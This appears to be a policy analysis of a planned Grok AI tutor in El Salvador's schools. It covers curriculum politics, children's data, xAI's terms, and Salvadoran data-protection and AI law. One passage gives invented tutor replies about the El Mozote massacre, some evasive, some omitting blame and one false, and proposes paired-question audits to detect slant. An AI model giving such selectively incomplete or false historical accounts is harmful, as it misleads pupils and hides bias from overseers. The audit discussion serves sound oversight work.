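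Bukele's government has actively used its power over what public schools teach. In 2024 he announced that schools would no longer carry messages he considered "unnatural, anti-God, and anti-family", a policy that has removed material with a gender perspective, according to Infobae's *Bukele appoints army officer as El Salvador's new Minister of Education* (2025).

On 2 October 2025 the ministry banned inclusive language, such as "todes" in place of the masculine "todos" for a mixed group. The order covers the ministry's materials, content and books. A tutor that follows the order would need instructions to avoid such words, and perhaps to correct pupils who use them. The ministry would then be deciding how the tutor handles a political question, as it already does for textbooks.

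The ministry is also replacing the whole curriculum, for $71.4 million. Two teachers' organisations told El Diario de Hoy, in an article reproduced by El Salvador Now, that the law on teaching careers entitles teachers to be consulted and that the ministry had not consulted them. Alex Granados, of the ministry's curriculum department, said it would gradually publish the materials on its website. This is a useful safeguard because critics can then read the textbooks, and publishing the tutor's instructions would be equally useful.

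Karla Trigueros, the education minister, is a serving army captain. Bukele appointed her in August 2025 to carry out a "profound transformation" of the school system. Her position is awkward because her ministry decides what children learn about the civil war of 1980 to 1992, in which the army fought, though her rank is not evidence of how she wants history taught.

### A history question

A ninth grader might ask the tutor what happened at El Mozote, where soldiers killed hundreds of villagers, many of them children, in December 1981. A United Nations truth commission reported in 1993 that the army's Atlacatl Battalion was responsible. The tutor could answer in several ways (these replies are invented).

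| Reply | Possible cause | Who would notice a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers of the Atlacatl Battalion killed hundreds of villagers | Sound training or a good textbook | Nobody, since there is none |
| Hundreds of civilians died there during the war | An instruction to avoid blame, or a vague textbook | A teacher or relative who knows the history |
| Let's get back to today's lesson | A limit on subjects | The pupil |
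| Guerrillas killed the villagers | A mistake or a political slant | Most informed adults, if they saw it |

The second reply is the hardest to catch because everything in it is true. A filter for false statements would let it through, and a pupil who hadn't heard of El Mozote wouldn't know that the reply leaves out who did the killing. A teacher might notice, but only by reading the conversation.

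The same can happen with answers about the state of emergency that El Salvador declared against the gangs in March 2022. A fair answer would include both the steep fall in murders and the arrest of more than 80,000 people, many of whom human rights groups consider innocent. An answer that mentioned only the fall in murders would please the government. xAI wants the government as a reference customer, so it would have little commercial reason to object, and nor would any other supplier.

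A girl whose father is in prison under the state of emergency would notice what the tutor left out, but she might not object if she thought someone could read what she wrote.

Outsiders could check for slant without seeing the model's internal workings. They could ask the tutor 50 contested questions in Spanish, 20 times each, and include some pairs, such as "What did this government do badly?" and the same question about an earlier government. The pairs would show whether the tutor treated the two differently, for example by listing four failures for one and changing the subject for the other. Giving the same questions to all three suppliers' tutors would help to show whether the cause was Grok or the ministry's material. Outsiders would need to repeat the test after every change to the model or the instructions.

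### What a tutor records about a child

A tutor has to keep some records so that it can return to topics a pupil got wrong, such as equivalent fractions, and so that teachers can investigate bad replies. A typical system can record much more than marks.

| Type of record | Examples |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, school, grade, account |
| Schoolwork | Answers, mistakes, hints, minutes spent |
| Conversation | Everything the pupil types, possibly voice recordings |
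| Technical data | Device, time of use, approximate location |
| Estimates | Two grades behind in mathematics; gives up quickly |
| Private life | A parent's arrest, an illness, not enough food at home |

The last type is hard to avoid because children volunteer it. A pupil who gets one reply a minute for half an hour a week would have about 1,200 exchanges with the tutor in a 40-week school year, and 14,400 over twelve grades. Few teachers have had such a detailed record of a child, and this one could be copied to another country in a second.

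The estimates can also harm pupils when they are wrong. If the software wrongly rates an eight-year-old boy as weak at mathematics, it may keep giving him easy exercises, and his later record will then seem to confirm the estimate.

### Whether pupils' conversations could train Grok

The promised "datasets" might include pupils' conversations or only statistics about them. Under xAI's standard terms, the version of Grok the schools use would determine whether the company could train models on the conversations.

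| Term | Standard business service | Ordinary consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | No, with a qualification | Yes by default, with an opt-out for users who log in |
| Deletion | Within 30 days of the session, with exceptions | Not covered here by a fixed period |
| Who may use it | Adults | People aged 13 or over |

xAI's business terms rule out training on users' content "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings". A customer could therefore presumably allow it, and the government might have done so as part of the deal. For the consumer app, ConductAtlas' *xAI Terms of Service*, an outside analysis, describes training by default. An older version of the consumer terms, from April 2025, gave xAI a permanent right to use people's content to improve its products. If a school told pupils to use the ordinary app, their conversations could be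 used to train a future model.

The business terms also require users to be at least 18, so they would evidently need changes to suit a school tutor. Other AI companies have written terms for schools. Where American student privacy law applies, Anthropic's *K12 Terms* place pupils' data under the school's control, and OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* include a separate agreement on student data. The Salvadoran contract could contain similar terms.

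xAI could learn from pupils' conversations even without training on them. Its business terms let it create anonymous data from customers' use, as long as the data doesn't reveal what anyone wrote. xAI owns that data and can use it for any lawful purpose. A finding that 40% of third graders make the same mistake in subtraction would probably qualify, and would help xAI improve a tutor for another country. This use would do children little harm, but El Salvador might reasonably want a share of the benefit.

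Under the same terms, the customer owns the tutor's replies but can't use them to train another AI model unless the order form allows it. If these terms apply to El Salvador, it would need that permission to train its own tutor on saved replies. xAI also keeps any technology it develops under the contract.

Customers can choose a stricter option called zero data retention, under which xAI deletes each conversation once it has replied, or within an hour at most. This protects privacy, but xAI would have no record to examine if a parent reported a harmful reply a week later. The ministry would have to keep its own copy of the conversations in a system it controls and secures.

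Timing matters because the ministry can delete a stored conversation, but once a company has trained a model on it, nobody can reliably remove its effect on the model.

An incident in July 2026 gives some reason to check how xAI handles data in practice, as well as its terms. A security researcher found that xAI's programming tool, Grok Build, was uploading much more of customers' code than it needed, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The company promised to delete everything uploaded until then, and said that it never kept data from customers with zero-retention agreements. The tool has nothing to do with schools, but exposure of pupils' data would be harder to remedy, because a child's medical history can't be replaced like a password.

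### Consent and the data protection law

El Salvador's main privacy law is the Legislative Assembly's *Ley para la Protección de Datos Personales* (2024). By default, it requires free, specific and informed consent to use personal data, and it makes using children's data without their parents' prior consent a very serious offence. A parent might conclude that the school needs their signature before their child can use the tutor.

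Article 46 lets public bodies process personal data without express consent when they are exercising their legal powers. Teaching is plainly one of the education ministry's powers, so the ministry could argue that the article covers the tutor. A parent could reply that the offence concerning children's data has no exception for ministries, and that the law separately protects children's best interests. A court or the supervising agency would have to decide who is right.

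The article on consent refers to children's developing abilities rather than setting an age at which they can decide for themselves, so a 16-year-old's view should count for more than a seven-year-old's. Whoever is right about consent, the law requires clear information for parents and children, in language suited to the child's age.

| What a parent may want | Position when a public body holds the data |
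|---|---|
| See the child's record | Yes, free, normally within 20 working days |
| Know who has consulted it, and why | Yes |
| Correct a mistake | Yes |
| Have the record deleted | Only if a legal obligation requires deletion |
| Refuse the processing | Not if a task in the public interest requires it |

Parents can therefore find out a lot about what the tutor says and what happens to their children's data, but they can stop very little of it. If the ministry treats the tutor as part of ordinary schooling, a family may have no more right to refuse it than to refuse a textbook.

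Sensitive data, which includes health, religious belief, political ideology and family circumstances, has stronger protection and normally requires written consent. The law is designed for organisations that ask for such information on a form. It works poorly for a tutor, because a pupil can mention his mother's illness during a spelling exercise, before anyone has asked for consent. The supplier could reduce the problem by detecting and deleting such remarks, but it would have to keep any that suggest a child is in danger.

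### Sharing data with companies, the police and other countries

The ministry can pass pupils' data to a contractor without consent if the contractor needs it to provide a service. The contractor must sign a confidentiality agreement and obey the same data rules. This would probably allow xAI to process and answer pupils' questions. Training Grok for xAI's other customers would be much harder to justify as part of the service to the ministry.

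The promised datasets might fall under a different exception. Public bodies can share data without consent for statistics, science or the general interest if they first anonymise or pseudonymise it. Anonymised data can no longer be traced to a person, while pseudonymised data replaces the name with a code that somebody with the key can reverse. Conversations are hard to disguise because a pupil's own words can identify her even without the key, for example if she mentions being the only girl in sixth grade in a named village.

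Other parts of the state may also be able to obtain the records. The law lets public bodies share data with each other to carry out their legal duties, and with investigators looking into crimes. It doesn't cover data processing for public security. The girl who told the tutor about her father's arrest has good reason to wonder who could read what she said. In El Salvador Now's *Organizations call for veto of new cybersecurity and personal data laws* (2024), civil society groups complained that the law didn't bind the police, whom they accused of using fraudulent files to detain thousands of innocent people. Their complaint doesn't show that the police want pupils' conversations, but a contract could still forbid police access without a court order.

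If xAI processes the conversations abroad, the data can go only to countries that offer comparable protection, unless the sender guarantees that protection itself. Article 44 also requires the person's prior consent unless an international agreement provides otherwise. It is unclear whether this requirement overrides the ministry's freedom to use contractors without consent. The sender also has to notify the supervising agency of the transfer, so the agency should have a record if pupils' data is leaving the country.

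The fines for the most serious offences are 26 to 40 times the monthly minimum wage, which was about 409 dollars in 2025. The maximum is therefore about 16,000 dollars, less than 1% of the lowest estimate above for a year of tutoring at xAI's list prices. The schedule of fines doesn't specify whether misuse of a million pupils' data would count as one offence or many. The agency can also order an offender to remedy the violation, which could matter more to a company than the fine.

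Security is a concern because an earlier leak exposed the data of 5.1 million Salvadorans. La Prensa Gráfica's *Government of El Salvador omits security measures in data protection law* (2024) reported that the government had dropped the articles on security from its bill. The final law partly addresses this omission by making it a serious offence to ignore security measures set by the supervising agency.

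The Agencia de Ciberseguridad del Estado set out those measures in September 2025 in its *Políticas de Actuación y Manejo de Datos Personales* (2025). They include encryption, restricted access, privacy impact assessments and annual audits. All of these would suit a school tutor, but the policies contain nothing specific to children. After a breach, organisations have 72 hours to inform the agency, the public prosecutor and the people affected.

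### The law promoting AI

A second law, the Legislative Assembly's *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* of February 2025, mainly aims to attract AI developers. Under it, registered companies aren't liable for other people's misuse of their tools if they have made reasonable efforts to meet the standards. xAI might use this defence if a pupil tricked the tutor into writing something harmful, but it would be a poor defence if the tutor gave a harmful answer to an ordinary question.

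The law also protects experiments, so Bukele's word "testbed" may matter legally. But the law defines a test environment as isolated and virtual, and it doesn't protect anything that is commercial or directly interferes with users' rights. A classroom of real children doesn't fit that definition well. xAI would have a stronger case if the national AI agency, ANIA, admitted the tutor to its supervised test programme, which offers twelve months without penalties, renewable once.

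*Disposiciones Relativas a la Implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025), the detailed rules from the Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA), defines "proprietary" data in companies' favor. The definition covers data from users' interactions with a company's service, which could include a pupil's conversation with Grok. Pupils keep their rights under the data protection law, because the AI law requires compliance with it, but xAI could argue that it owns any data the data protection law doesn't forbid it to use. For joint projects, the AI law says ownership depends on the contract.

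The rules require registration only when AI is decisive in certain decisions. In education these are admission, large-scale grading, progress from one grade to the next, and professional certification. A tutor wouldn't have to be registered for choosing a pupil's next exercise, but it would if it decided who repeats a grade. Registration comes with a risk assessment and tests for bias. The duty falls on whoever operates the system, probably the ministry, and not on a company that only supplies the model.

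For a registered system, ANIA can ask for general descriptions, performance figures and statistical summaries of the data, but it can't demand source code, the model's weights or raw training data, or force the company to accept an outside audit. A company might also claim that its system instructions are a trade secret. A school tutor needs an independent audit, so the contract would have to require one.

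### Where a parent could complain

A parent who wants to see a child's record would start with the ministry's data protection officer. If the officer refuses or doesn't answer, the parent can complain to the Agencia de Ciberseguridad del Estado (ACE), the state cybersecurity agency, which supervises the data protection law and can open a case in response.

ACE is not independent of the president. Under the cybersecurity law, *Decreto N.° 143*, the president appoints the agency's director for renewable three-year terms and can remove them for listed reasons, such as a serious failure of duty. Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that the agency could use its powers to delete criticism of the government from the internet. In El Salvador Now's *New cybersecurity and data laws raise concerns of censorship and transparency* (2024), Hugo Sánchez of the Salvadoran journalists' association warned that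 public figures could use the law's "right to be forgotten" to suppress journalists' investigations.

The law includes some checks. Close relatives of the president and party officials can't hold the agency's top posts, and an outside firm has to audit it every year. ACE might be willing to act against a foreign company that had leaked children's data, but it seems less likely to rule that the president's best-known school project lacked parents' consent.

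ANIA has a similar problem, since the president also appoints its head, and it has to promote AI as well as supervise it. Its advisory committee has seats for universities, industry, health, finance and security, but none for schools or parents. When an organisation breaks the rules, ANIA normally first gives it advice and at least 60 days to comply, although it can act at once against an imminent danger.

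If software makes a harmful decision about a child's education without meaningful human review, the family has a right to an explanation and to challenge the decision. This would help a pupil if an AI system failed him in an exam, but probably not if the tutor taught him a false version of history, because teaching something false isn't a decision.

Families would have little direct recourse against xAI. Its standard business terms create no contract between xAI and the people who use a customer's product, so a parent would normally have to go through the ministry. Users of the ordinary app do have a contract with xAI, but since October 2026 the consumer terms have sent disputes to Texas courts, according to ConductAtlas.

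Parents may be able to seek help outside the Salvadoran government, from the World Bank. For loans that pay for results, the bank assesses the borrower's systems for managing environmental and social risks before approval. People who believe that a programme it supports has harmed them can use its complaints service. This would help parents only if the tutor in their child's school was part of AprendES. The bank can't fine xAI or order it to delete anything, but it can press a government that wants the rest of its loan.
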